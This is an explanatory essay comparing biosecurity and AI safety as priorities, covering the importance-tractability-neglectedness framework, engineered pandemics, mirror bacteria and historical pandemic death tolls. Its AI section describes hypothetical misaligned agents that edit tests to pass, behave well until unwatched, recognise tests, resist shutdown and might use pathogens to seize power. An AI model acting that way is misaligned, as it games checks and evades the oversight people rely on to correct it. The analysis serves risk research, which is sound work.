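# Biosecurity or AI safety: how the two causes compare as priorities

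## The two causes and how they are compared

Biosecurity and AI safety both address dangers that could kill a large part of humanity or end its prospects. Biosecurity deals with pandemics and other biological disasters, whatever their origin. AI safety is technical and policy work to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing catastrophe. Many people who study such dangers rank these two highest, and a donor with a fixed budget or a graduate choosing a first job usually has to choose between them. The comparison developed mostly within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money or work. Much of the vocabulary used to compare the two causes comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, and Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy.

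### What biosecurity covers

A pandemic can begin when an animal virus crosses into people, when a pathogen escapes from a laboratory, or when somebody releases one on purpose. Most public money and most careers in biosecurity go to ordinary preparedness, which includes watching for known diseases, updating the flu vaccine each year, and getting ready for another outbreak like COVID-19. Only a small part of the work concerns catastrophic biological risk, meaning the risk of a pandemic or other biological event severe enough to threaten civilisation. The main worry there is an engineered pathogen.

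Planning for the worst case changes which defences look good. Health services mostly notice an outbreak when patients turn up ill, but a "stealth" pathogen could spread for months or years before anyone had symptoms. Finding it would take something like metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample (of city wastewater, say) and so can detect a microbe nobody was looking for. Someone designing a pathogen can also try to make it evade known vaccines. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* reports that the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt therefore expects the best protection against human-made pandemics to come from physics and engineering. A good mask, for example, stops particles whatever their genome. Other worst-case work tries to prevent the threat from arising, through synthesis screening (checks by DNA manufacturers on what customers order and who they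 are) or by persuading scientists not to build mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms made of mirror-image molecules that immune systems might fail to recognise.

The line between the two kinds of work is blurry. A vaccine that worked against a whole family of viruses would help in both a bad flu year and a biological attack. But the line matters a great deal when people count resources, because ordinary preparedness is a much larger activity.

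### What AI safety covers

AI safety also covers two distinct problems, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that a person deliberately does with an AI system's help. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems pursue aims that people did not intend and can no longer correct. A perfectly obedient system would remove the second danger but not the first, since it would obey a terrorist too. Work on misuse therefore concentrates on who may use a system and which requests it refuses, while work on loss of control concentrates on how training shapes a system's behaviour and whether people could notice that training had gone wrong and stop the system.

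In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, writes that loss of control is perhaps the greatest of the AI risks and also the least understood. He adds that a state that fears being left behind for good might attack a rival that is about to pull ahead in AI. This danger fits neither cause well, since people would disagree about whether preventing such a war is AI safety or diplomacy.

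### Where the causes meet

Biosecurity is defined by a kind of weapon or accident and AI safety by a technology, so one event can fall under both. The two causes overlap in three places.

People might use AI to make pathogens. Both causes cover this risk, which AI safety researchers call misuse and biosecurity researchers call an engineered pandemic. A chatbot could coach someone through laboratory work that would otherwise take years of training. A biological AI model, which learns from protein or DNA sequences and then predicts or designs new ones, could help an expert make a pathogen worse than any nature has produced. The important quantity is uplift, which is how much better people do a task with the AI system than with other resources such as the internet.

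A misaligned AI, one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, might use pathogens as weapons. 80,000 Hours point out that an engineered disease would take fewer resources than, say, launching a nuclear missile, so a system that had escaped human control could use one to bargain with humanity or to weaken it before seizing power. If that is right, respirators and early warning are also a modest defence against hostile AI, because they would block this method of attack but not others.

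AI could also strengthen the defence. Todd expects rapid AI progress to bring new treatments for disease, and wastewater sequencing already depends on software that can pick out a rare or fast-growing genome. It is unclear how much this would offset the added danger. An attacker needs only one success, whereas a treatment has to be made, tested and delivered to billions of people, and better software speeds up only some of those steps.

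### Extinction or catastrophe

Comparing the size of the two problems requires defining which outcomes to count. A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity; forecasting studies on these two causes set the threshold at 10%. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's future potential.

Todd illustrates the gap by comparing two nuclear wars. One kills 99% of people but civilisation recovers, while the other kills everyone. The second war is about 1% worse if only people now alive count, but vastly worse if future generations also count, because it prevents all of them from existing. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another hundred million years on Earth, at one generation a century, that would be a million generations.

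Two problems can swap ranks depending on whether they are compared by the chance of catastrophe or the chance of extinction, even if all the underlying estimates stay the same. In an invented example, one problem has a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe, and one in a thousand of those catastrophes would end in extinction. Another has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and half of those would end in extinction. The first problem is four times as large when measured by the chance of catastrophe, but the second is 125 times as large when measured by the chance of extinction (0.5% against 0.004%).

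Something similar happens with biosecurity and AI safety. Societies have recovered from pandemics that killed half their people, so even a very deadly pandemic need not be an existential catastrophe, although 80,000 Hours think an engineered pathogen might leave a civilisation too damaged ever to recover. Losing control of AI might cause an existential catastrophe with few deaths, if people survived but never again had a say in their own future. A count of global catastrophes would miss this case, so the stricter measure, which counts only existential catastrophes, tends to favour AI safety. Existential risk is also much harder to estimate. The median forecasts for biology that 80,000 Hours quote differ about threefold on catastrophe by 2100 and five-hundredfold on extinction.

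### Three factors that multiply

Most comparisons of the two causes use a framework with three factors, scale (or importance), tractability and neglectedness, because the size of a problem alone doesn't determine how much good additional money would do. According to the reference entry *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky worked out an informal version around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt gave it a formula in late 2014. The formula reached a wide audience through 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*.

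Each factor answers a plain question and has units of its own.

| Factor | Question | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | How much good would solving the whole problem do? | good done / % of the problem solved |
| Tractability | What share of the problem does a given percentage increase in resources solve? | % of the problem solved / % increase in resources |
| Neglectedness | How few resources does the problem already receive? | % increase in resources / extra dollar |

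Multiply the three and the middle terms cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

The remaining point of comparison is the marginal value of a dollar, which is the good done by the next dollar spent rather than the average for all dollars spent so far. An extra year of someone's work can be used as the unit instead of a dollar.

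Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People take the easiest opportunities first, so later money has to go to harder ones. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of two problems, one receiving $1 billion a year and the other $10 billion, where doubling the effort would solve the same share of each, perhaps 10%. The doubling costs $1 billion for the first problem and $10 billion for the second, so each dollar solves ten times as large a share of the first.

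In symbols, let V be the value of solving the whole problem, R the resources that already go to it, and p(R) the share of the problem that those resources solve. The value of the next dollar is V × dp/dR, and this can be rewritten as

V × (R × dp/dR) × (1/R)

which is scale times tractability times neglectedness. If returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling of resources solves the same further share of the problem, the middle term is a constant and neglectedness is simply one over the budget. 80,000 Hours think the logarithmic shape the most plausible, though they allow that returns might fall somewhat faster or slower.

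### An example with invented numbers

Suppose problem A carries a 1% risk of an existential catastrophe and receives $1 billion a year, while problem B carries a 0.1% risk and receives $100 million. Suppose also that increasing the funding for either problem by 1% would remove a thousandth of its risk.

For A, a 1% increase in spending costs $10 million and removes a thousandth of its 1% risk, which is one chance in 100,000, or one in a million for each $1 million. For B, a 1% increase costs $1 million and removes a thousandth of its 0.1% risk, which is also one in a million. The next dollar therefore does as much good for B as for A, even though A is ten times as dangerous.

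Now change one thing about A at a time and leave B alone.

| Case | Risk | Resources a year | Share of the risk removed by 1% more resources | Risk removed by the next $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.1% | $100 million | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| A | 1% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 1 in a million |
| A with three times the risk | 3% | $1 billion | 0.1% | 3 in a million |
| A with five times the resources | 1% | $5 billion | 0.1% | 0.2 in a million |
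| A with a quarter of the tractability | 1% | $1 billion | 0.025% | 0.25 in a million |

People who argue for AI safety only because they think AI is the larger risk are comparing the two causes on a single factor, and so are people who argue for biosecurity only because they think its methods are better understood.

One fact can also count for a cause on one factor and against it on another. 80,000 Hours observes that biosecurity can draw on the large, well-established fields of public health and medicine, while AI safety has several competing schools and few points of general agreement. This makes biosecurity more tractable but less neglected, and whether the two effects cancel depends on the size of each.

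### What the framework leaves out

The numbers are rough. 80,000 Hours score each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two points mean a factor of ten, and then add the scores. They have reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the totals differ by at least four points, a hundredfold difference. They treat a gap of three points, about thirtyfold, as something of a close call. By that standard, the scores alone can't support a claim that one of the two causes is five times better than the other.

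Tractability is the hardest factor to score. The post *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* explains the switch from a qualitative rating to the share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve. That share is somewhere between 10% and 100% for an easy problem and perhaps 1% for one where progress is slow. Evaluators have to guess the percentage when there is no record of past results.

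Another assumption is that returns diminish smoothly. In a very small field they may rise for a while, and 80,000 Hours mentions fewer than a hundred people as the sort of size where this could happen. A harder case for the assumption is a problem where work has no benefit until the solution is complete. Half a method for controlling a very capable AI might protect nobody. The usual reply is that no one knows how much work the full method would take. If the true amount could as easily be $1 billion as $10 billion or $100 billion, each doubling of effort has about the same chance of completing the method, so the *expected* returns are still logarithmic. I find no comparable reply for a field where early work makes later work easier. For such cases, William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later proposed replacing neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work changes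 the value of additional work, as the entry *ITN framework* describes.

Comparing one year's spending on the two causes can also mislead, because it treats supplies and research alike. Annual spending is the right measure for a stockpile of masks, which expires and must be replaced. For research, the right measure is the total ever spent on a question, because later researchers can build on earlier results.

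How a problem is defined affects the comparison even more. 80,000 Hours cite an estimate of about $130 billion a year for dealing with disease outbreaks of every kind, while Todd puts spending aimed at worst-case pandemics at probably under $10 billion. Using the narrower figure makes biosecurity look more than ten times as neglected. That is legitimate only if scale is also measured for worst-case pandemics alone, and if the tractability score accounts for the help that ordinary public health work provides against them. Overlap between the causes can also distort the comparison. Suppose half the risk of an engineered pandemic comes from attackers who would need AI. Including that half under both causes counts it twice, but including it only under AI safety makes respirators look half as useful as they are.

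The framework also ranks problems rather than the projects donors fund. An excellent project on the lower-ranked problem can easily do more good than a mediocre one on the higher-ranked problem. Where good data on particular projects exist, comparing their cost-effectiveness directly makes more sense.

The three factors also leave out personal fit. 80,000 Hours scores it separately, adding up to four points, because the best performers in a field often achieve 10 to 100 times as much as the median. Four points represent a hundredfold difference, which is also the gap 80,000 Hours looks for before trusting a ranking of problems. A gifted virologist may therefore do more good in biosecurity even if AI safety ranks higher for people in general. Fit matters much less to donors, who contribute money rather than skills.

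Large donors face a different difficulty because big grants change the ranking. If a donor gives $100 million a year to problem B from the example, B's resources double. With logarithmic returns, the next dollar to B does half as much good as the donor's first dollar did, so problem A, which started level with B, is now twice as good a place to give.

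## Arguments that a pandemic or an AI system could end civilisation

Each cause deserves a high rank only if the worst outcome it guards against is possible. No engineered pandemic or AI system has ever ended a civilisation, so both arguments depend on a series of reasoning steps, and a reader may accept some steps and reject others.

### From natural pathogens to designed ones

Natural selection favours pathogens that spread. Killing the host does not help a virus and often prevents it from infecting others, so the diseases people have faced so far are probably not the most harmful that biology allows. Evolution does not specifically favour a virus that is highly contagious, slow to show symptoms and nearly always fatal. Someone designing a virus could try to combine all three traits, although nobody has shown that a single organism can have them all.

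The tools for designing pathogens are also improving. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who then ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity programme, says that Soviet scientists created plague strains resistant to 16 kinds of antibiotic, and that forty more years of technology make future weapons much scarier. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Precipice* that cheaper biotechnology also increases the number of people who could do such work. As that number grows, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to kill on a huge scale.

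A contagious pathogen needs only a small release, because the people it infects spread it to others. To reach most of humanity, it would still have to escape efforts to contain it, and Snyder-Beattie describes two ways that could happen. It might spread unnoticed, as HIV did for more than 50 years before doctors discovered it in the 1980s. HIV passes between people with some difficulty, but an airborne virus that went unnoticed for as long could have reached almost everyone. Or the pathogen might persist in the environment, like the fungal infections that have driven some frog species extinct.

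The last step of the argument is that mass death could lead to permanent collapse. This step has the least evidence. Snyder-Beattie supports it with an analogy to a bicycle, which needs momentum to stay up and is hard to get going again after a fall.

### Why a pandemic might leave survivors

The great bubonic plagues killed 25 to 50% of people in the regions they struck, yet Ord himself concludes that civilisation would probably survive a similar death rate worldwide. There is much less historical evidence about a worldwide death rate of 99%, at which most of the people who run power stations and ports would be dead and no untouched region could send help.

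Extinction is much harder to cause than collapse. A disease that killed 99.9% of eight billion people would leave eight million alive, some of them on remote islands, on ships or in bunkers. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that the far future matters enormously and that biology could cause a major global catastrophe, but gives reasons to doubt that it poses a significant risk of extinction. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how the disease would reach the last isolated groups, or why they would never rebuild. Possible answers include repeated attacks and a pathogen that survives in animals or soil until people leave shelter.

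Virulence may also limit spread, since a patient who dies within two days meets few people. But if death comes months after infection, the pathogen has already spread to others, and the patient's death barely slows it. The limit also works partly through natural selection over many generations, whereas a designed pathogen might do its damage in one fast epidemic.

People also respond more strongly to deadlier diseases. Snyder-Beattie thinks COVID-19 was in a dangerous middle range, deadly enough to kill millions but too mild to make governments do whatever it took to stop it. He thinks a more lethal virus might have met a response strong enough to contain it. South Korea did contain SARS, a deadlier coronavirus. This argument is weakest for a silent pathogen, because people don't change their behaviour before they know there is a threat.

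States have little reason to use a contagious weapon because it also endangers them. Snyder-Beattie calls this a strong argument and offers two answers. A government might keep such a weapon to retaliate after it had already lost everything. And the Soviet Union invested heavily in smallpox, which is very contagious, through a programme that had acquired its own bureaucratic interests. The danger to themselves also wouldn't deter people who want to die with everyone else, and a pathogen could be released by accident.

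These objections weaken the claim that a pandemic could cause extinction more than they weaken the claim that it could cause a catastrophe. Most also assume a disease that lives in people and spreads between them.

### Mirror bacteria

The most detailed public account of a biological threat outside that assumption concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, a property that chemists call chirality. All known life uses right-handed building blocks in DNA and RNA and left-handed ones in proteins. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite of each. Existing life cannot evolve into one, because every kind of molecule would have to reverse at the same time, but a laboratory might one day build such a cell.

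In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) that nobody make mirror bacteria. Some of them had long hoped to make such bacteria, and most had started out sceptical of the danger. A 299-page technical report accompanied their article.

The first step in the argument is that a mirror bacterium could probably live outside the laboratory. It could not use most of the sugars and amino acids around it, but some nutrients have no handedness, and these occur in soil, in water and inside animals in quantities that could support growth. It would probably grow more slowly than ordinary bacteria.

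Bacteria constantly enter the body through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the immune system normally clears them. It recognises them largely by the shape of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's reversed molecules have the wrong shape for most immune receptors. A second line of defence, which includes antibodies, usually needs to cut up a bacterium's proteins and display the pieces. Experiments show that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably provoke antibodies. A mirror bacterium might therefore multiply unchecked in the body and kill without producing a toxin.

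Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, compare the effects of chiral mismatch with those seen in children born with a defect in one part of the immune system. Two such disorders cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Chiral mismatch would probably impair more of the immune system than either disorder does.

The last step in the argument is that mirror bacteria would spread through the environment. Phages, the viruses that are the most common cause of death among bacteria, could not reproduce in a mirror cell, and many of the microbes that graze on bacteria could not digest one. Animals, travellers and ocean currents would carry the survivors to new places, where they would evolve and diversify. Because plant and animal immune systems also depend on molecular shape, Adamala and colleagues "cannot rule out" lethal infections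 across a substantial fraction of species, including humans. Snyder-Beattie imagines traces of mirror bacteria nearly everywhere, so that people would live as if they had no immune system, though he does not expect the bacteria to take over the soil.

If all this is right, most of the objections above do not apply to mirror bacteria. Killing the host would not slow them much, because they could also live outside it. Isolation would only postpone exposure, and a society could not rebuild in the usual way while its crops and livestock kept dying. The risk of blowback would still deter a rational state but would not prevent an accident.

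### What remains uncertain about mirror life

One uncertainty is when mirror bacteria could be made. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least a decade away, and The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* reports researchers' estimate that it would take ten to 30 years and about half a billion dollars. Nobody has yet assembled a living cell, mirror-image or normal, from non-living parts.

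Estimates of the danger vary even among people who take it seriously. IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* reports that Michael Kay, one of the 38, told the press there was not enough information for a definitive estimate. Snyder-Beattie puts the chance that a release would be catastrophic above 10% but not necessarily above 80%. Much depends on how the immune system's defences interact. Some do not rely on handedness, and Cooper and Sweere explain that if these work in parallel with the impaired ones, they could partly compensate for them, but if the defences work in series, the failure of one could disable them all. Their primer is not an independent check, since Cooper is one of the 38 and Sweere works for a fund devoted to the issue.

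Imperiale and Casadevall (2026), who are outside the group, note in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that some bacteria already carry coats containing mirror-form amino acids, and that a vaccine against one such coat, on the anthrax bacterium, produced antibodies. The immune system is therefore not completely defenceless, although they would not want to rely on such a response for survival. They also raise the possibility that mirror microbes already live undetected on Earth, which would suggest that the biosphere can cope with them, but they know of no evidence that any do. They still conclude that the risks of making mirror organisms far outweigh the benefits.

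Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist who makes mirror-image molecules, is the best-known critic. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?*, Zhu (2025) questions the calls for restraint, and Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* quotes Zhu's warning that anxieties should not "obscure our judgement of the underlying unknowns". Zhu mainly worries that fear of an organism that is still a distant prospect could halt useful work on molecules. Zhu and the 38 disagree less than it seems, because the 38 also want most research on mirror molecules to continue, though they would ban the production of a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins.

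*Moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, an essay by a self-described non-biologist, estimates the risk at about 10%, up from nearly zero before the technical report appeared. It argues partly that newly identified risks usually shrink on inspection. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because if 10% is the right estimate today, it will probably fall as evidence comes in but will otherwise rise a long way, so the average stays at 10%. The comparison with past scares is a stronger argument, though one of the essay's examples, the hole in the ozone layer, was a real danger that governments acted to reduce. The essay also includes a reason for greater concern, which is that if human immunity failed, that of other mammals probably would too, so an outbreak able to kill tens of thousands could about as easily kill tens of millions.

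### Thorstad's critique

A year before the mirror-life article, the philosopher David Thorstad argued that effective altruists had never made a proper public case for existential biological risk. In his blog series *Exaggerating the Risks*, he first collects about a dozen grounds for doubt from health researchers, biosecurity specialists and policymakers, then asks whether the opposing arguments overcome them. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) tests Ord's estimate of a one in 30 chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100.

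Ord describes a series of escapes of pathogens from laboratories. Thorstad accepts that these happened, but replies that they are a reason to fear something like the 1918 flu, which nobody thinks had a one in 30 chance of ending civilisation. A thousand-page report for the US government on the riskiest pathogen research modelled at most 80 million deaths and did not mention existential risk. Ord also stresses the size of the Soviet biological weapons programme, but Thorstad cites an expert's judgement that it never produced a weapon that could change the outcome of a battle. On amateurs and terrorists, Thorstad argues that Ord shows at best that some groups have wanted to commit mass killing. Ord gives no evidence that technology will soon give them the means to end civilisation, and only asks what would happen if it did.

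Replying to the post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Steven Byrnes objected to Thorstad's remark that 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would not produce one existential catastrophe. Byrnes argued that Thorstad should have considered repeats of natural pandemics in general, some of which would be far deadlier. He added that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, so studies of today's amateur biology or the Soviet Union's laboratories are weak evidence of what people could do in 2085. Vasco Grilo, who had reposted the piece, answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, and that Ord's number still looked ad hoc.

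Other readers challenged Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical. One, posting as ClimateDoc, counted two papers with seven authors in total and a panel of four as support for it. JWS pointed out that Thorstad had cited a forecasting tournament in which skilled generalists lowered their estimates of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens, but had left out that the specialists in the same study raised theirs.

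Thorstad's criticism of how Ord supports the number holds up, because Ord gives no derivation that an outsider could check, and a claim that large needs one. Thorstad's case is less convincing as evidence that the risk is tiny, since Thorstad proposes no figure and the expert consensus looks weak.

Some of the missing argument may exist in private. Thorstad reports that he struggled to get effective altruists to say directly what the threat is supposed to be. Many people in biosecurity withhold their detailed scenarios because a convincing account of how to kill everyone might help somebody do it. This caution is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a strong secret argument from a weak one, and newcomers defer to senior colleagues. Mirror bacteria are a partial exception. Scientists published their reasoning about the danger while the technology was still distant, so immunologists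 and ecologists could criticise it publicly. Their work supplies a specific mechanism, which is one of the things Thorstad had asked for, but it does not justify the figure of one in 30.

### How people could lose control of AI

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle in the debate about AI, where both sides argue mostly in public. The loss-of-control argument has four premises.

1. Companies will build AI agents that plan and act over long periods, and that outdo people at most of the skills that bring power, such as research, persuasion and hacking.
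2. Developers cannot specify such an agent's aims exactly. Training rewards behaviour, and many different aims produce the same behaviour on the examples that training covers.
3. For most aims, an agent does better if it keeps running, gathers resources and prevents anyone from changing its aims.
4. People will be poor at noticing and correcting the problem once such agents are widespread.

The second premise is the least intuitive. Suppose that a developer rewards a programming agent whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent may come to aim at writing correct code or at passing tests, and both aims produce the same behaviour during training. They lead to different behaviour once the agent finds a way to edit the tests. Better tests would fix this problem but leave others like it. The danger could be greater if an agent with the wrong aim were capable and understood its situation,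 because it would have a reason to behave well until the developer stopped checking.

The third premise does not assume that an AI system is malicious or values survival for its own sake. An agent told to run a factory for ten years cannot do so if somebody switches it off in the second year, so it has a reason to prevent that. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final aims lead to the same intermediate ones.

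The fourth depends on people as much as machines. Agents work quickly and in many copies, their reasoning is hard to inspect, and a company that pauses to investigate may fall behind a rival. Once hospitals, armies and banks rely on the agents, switching them off would itself do serious harm. The fear is that people would permanently lose their say over the future.

The argument depends on all four premises being true. If each had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. At 50% each, it would be about 6%. Modest disagreements about each premise therefore lead to large disagreements about the risk. Multiplying the probabilities can also understate the risk, because it leaves out any routes to the same outcome that the argument doesn't cover. Thorstad is as sceptical here as he is about biological risk, and three parts of his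 series discuss Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, which sets out the argument step by step.

### Objections to the loss-of-control argument

Some critics reject the idea that AI systems' aims are hidden and fragile. They point out that modern systems learn from human writing, absorb ordinary human norms from it, and mostly do what people ask. This is evidence against the second premise. But a system that only appeared to share human aims would also mostly do what people asked, and there are already recorded incidents of agents going beyond their instructions. Good behaviour should still carry some weight, because otherwise the premise would be impossible to refute, and it should carry more when the system could not tell that anyone was watching.

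Another objection is that the incentive in the third premise is strong only for agents with long-lasting, open-ended aims. An agent whose aim is to finish one report by Friday gains almost nothing from taking over a power grid. The usual reply is that customers will pay for agents with long-lasting, open-ended aims, to run a business or win a war, and that a few such agents might be enough.

Intelligence isn't enough to give an AI system power, because the system also needs electricity, chips and repairs, which currently depend on people. A system that destroyed industrial society would soon stop running, which is the AI version of blowback. This protection would weaken as robots took over maintenance, and meanwhile an AI system could pay or persuade people to act for it. Snyder-Beattie mentions a riskier strategy, in which a system uses biological weapons to devastate humanity and then rebuilds.

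Optimists about AI expect small failures to come first and to teach developers how to prevent large ones, as has happened in much of engineering. This works less well if developers correct only the failures they can see, because training may then favour agents that hide their failures. How often that would happen is an empirical question.

### Comparing the premises

The two arguments are strong in different places.

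| Step | Engineered pandemic | Mirror bacteria | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger can exist | Deadly and contagious pathogens exist; combining the worst traits is extrapolation | Sound in principle; nobody has built a living cell from parts | AI agents exist; agents that outdo people at most tasks are extrapolation |
| Somebody creates it | States have run weapons programmes; few people want to kill everyone | Scientists now mostly oppose it; an accident would require someone to build it first | Companies are trying to build such agents and need no bad intentions |
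| It overwhelms people | Epidemiology explains the spread; near-total mortality has no precedent | Inferred from mirror molecules and immune disorders | Mostly argued from incentives, with some evidence from tests and incidents |
| Nobody can recover | Doubtful if isolated groups survive | Plausible if the bacteria persist in the environment | Plausible if the agents can resist correction |

The argument that a pandemic could end civilisation starts from established science about contagion, immunity and mutation. It becomes speculative at the end, where it claims that a disease could kill nearly everyone or stop the survivors from recovering. The argument about AI becomes speculative earlier, because no mature theory predicts what aims a training process will produce. Its final step is easier to believe, though, because an agent that had taken control would have strong reasons to keep it,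 whereas a pandemic tends to run out of people to infect.

The two risks also differ in motive. An engineered pandemic requires either a serious accident or a person or state willing to release the pathogen, whereas people could lose control of an AI system through ordinary commercial work, even if everyone involved wants it to go well.

The threats also respond differently to defences. A virus changes by mutation and selection, which can defeat a vaccine but without foresight. A human attacker can choose a pathogen with known defences in mind, but has little control over the pathogen once it is released. Snyder-Beattie thinks that the defender can win in biology, whereas nuclear weapons get through however much the defender spends. Mirror bacteria would be harder to defend against, because they could start adapting to ordinary nutrients from the first day, while their potential predators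 would face little selection pressure to adapt to them until they were already common.

A capable AI agent could study a defence, look for gaps and wait for a chance to exploit them. It might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so the results may not show how it would act in real use. Mask tests avoid this problem because the particles will behave the same way in an emergency.

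## The record of pandemics, laboratory accidents, bioweapons and AI incidents

Estimating how often a disease or an AI agent does serious harm requires evidence as well as argument. The evidence about pandemics goes back centuries, and the evidence about laboratory accidents and biological weapons goes back several decades. Nearly all the evidence about AI agents breaking into other people's systems dates from 2026.

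### Death tolls as shares of world population

The Black Death of 1346–1353 killed 50 to 60% of Europeans, or about 50 million people, according to Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023). Other estimates are as low as about 40%. Nobody took a census, so historians estimate death rates from tax registers, parish records and graves in a few well-documented regions and apply them to the rest of the continent. This method overstates the total if the plague spared some of the undocumented regions. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe* links changes in farming to large regional differences in mortality.

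Nobody has a reliable worldwide count of deaths from the Black Death. CuencaHighLife's *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios* gives a range of 5 to 14% of humanity. What We Owe the Future's *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe* (2023) gives a best estimate of 10%, but also shows that the highest toll listed on Wikipedia would mean 44%. If the world then held around 450 million people, 50 million European deaths alone would be 11% of them, and 44% would require about 200 million deaths worldwide.

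Estimates of deaths from the 1918 influenza differ almost sixfold. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares a recent estimate of 17.4 million with an older one of 50 million, from researchers who thought the true number might be 100 million. According to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*, the accepted toll was 21.5 million in the 1920s, and the most common figure is now 40 to 50 million.

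The main difficulty in measuring the death toll of COVID-19 is deciding which deaths to count. Governments reported 7.0 million deaths from 2020 to 2023. WHO's *World health statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that earlier years would predict. That figure includes people who died because hospitals were full. The Economist's estimate, which Our World in Data prefers, had reached 27 million by November 2023.

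| Pandemic | Low estimate | Middle estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death | 5% | 10% | 14%, with an outlier of 44% |
| 1918 influenza | 0.95% | 2.7% | 5.4% |
| COVID-19, to 2023 | 0.09% (reported deaths) | 0.28% | 0.35% |

Of the three, only the Black Death may have reached the 10% threshold that forecasters use for a global catastrophe. Some regions have lost a much larger share of their people. The native population of the Americas fell by about 90% in the century after 1492, from some 54 million to 5.6 million, though war and slavery contributed along with new diseases.

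The 1918 influenza reached the Alaskan wilderness and Samoa, and death rates in such remote places were often unusually high. But American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no deaths. Remoteness alone may therefore not be enough for isolated groups to survive a terrible pandemic, though isolation did work in 1918 for people who enforced it in time.

### The chance of another COVID-19

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, a paper for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, put the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 at 2 to 3% a year. Over ten years that becomes 18 to 26%, and over 25 years 40 to 53%. The longer figures follow from the annual one. If the chance each year is p and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such pandemic in y years is

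1 − (1 − p)^y

With p at 2% and y at 25, that is 1 − 0.98^25, or 40%.

The annual figure comes from simulation, because a century of history contains too few large pandemics to estimate their frequency by counting them. Insurers use the same approach for earthquakes and storms. The modellers first used past outbreaks to set ranges for factors such as how often a new virus jumps from animals to people, how easily it spreads, what share of patients it kills and how soon vaccines arrive. A computer then drew a value from each range and ran the resulting epidemic through a model of world population and travel. The team repeated this to produce 100,000 simulated versions of the next year, which they ranked by number of deaths. If 2,500 of them were at least as bad as COVID-19, for example, the annual chance of a pandemic that bad would be 2.5%.

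Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4% of the model's simulated outbreaks but account for 68% of the expected deaths. The chance of one that kills at least 100 million is 0.6% a year, or 14% over 25 years. Even a once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic in the model kills 220 million people, or 2.8% of humanity, which is far short of 10%.

These numbers are less exact than they look. Most of the team worked at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, and the model code is proprietary, so outsiders cannot rerun it. The results also depend on which deaths one counts. The paper's comparison with past pandemics puts the chance of another pandemic on the scale of 1918 at under 1% per decade. Its main results give 5.8% per decade for 100 million deaths, which is about the same share of today's population as the lower estimates for 1918 were of the population then. The results differ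 mostly because the comparison sets simulated *reported* deaths against 1918 tolls that are reconstructions of all deaths. The COVID-19 estimate changes less when all deaths are counted. Comparing WHO's 22.1 million excess deaths with the simulated totals gives an annual chance of just under 3%, close to what the team found using reported deaths.

Other estimates are similar. Penn, on the disaster-risk site PreventionWeb, describes a study that used historical statistics to estimate the chance of a pandemic on the scale of 1918 at 0.3 to 1.9% a year. Allowing for the faster emergence of new diseases, the study estimated that another pandemic like COVID-19 could be expected within about 59 years. Devex's *How might probability inform policy on pandemics?* reports an earlier figure of 2.5 to 3.3% a year from the company Metabiota, but Madhav worked there at the time, so it is hardly independent.

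Madhav and colleagues leave out laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and call their results a lower bound. Their ranges also come from diseases that have already occurred. The model is therefore good evidence that pandemics that kill tens of millions are likely within a working lifetime, but it can't be used to estimate the odds of a pathogen designed to be worse than anything in the data.

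### What 200,000 years of survival imply

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. Toby Ord argues that if natural risks had a high chance of causing human extinction in any given century, humans would almost certainly have died out long ago.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, put this into a formula. If μ is a constant risk of extinction per year, the chance of surviving for t years is

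e^(−μt)

The table applies the same reasoning to three possible levels of risk per century.

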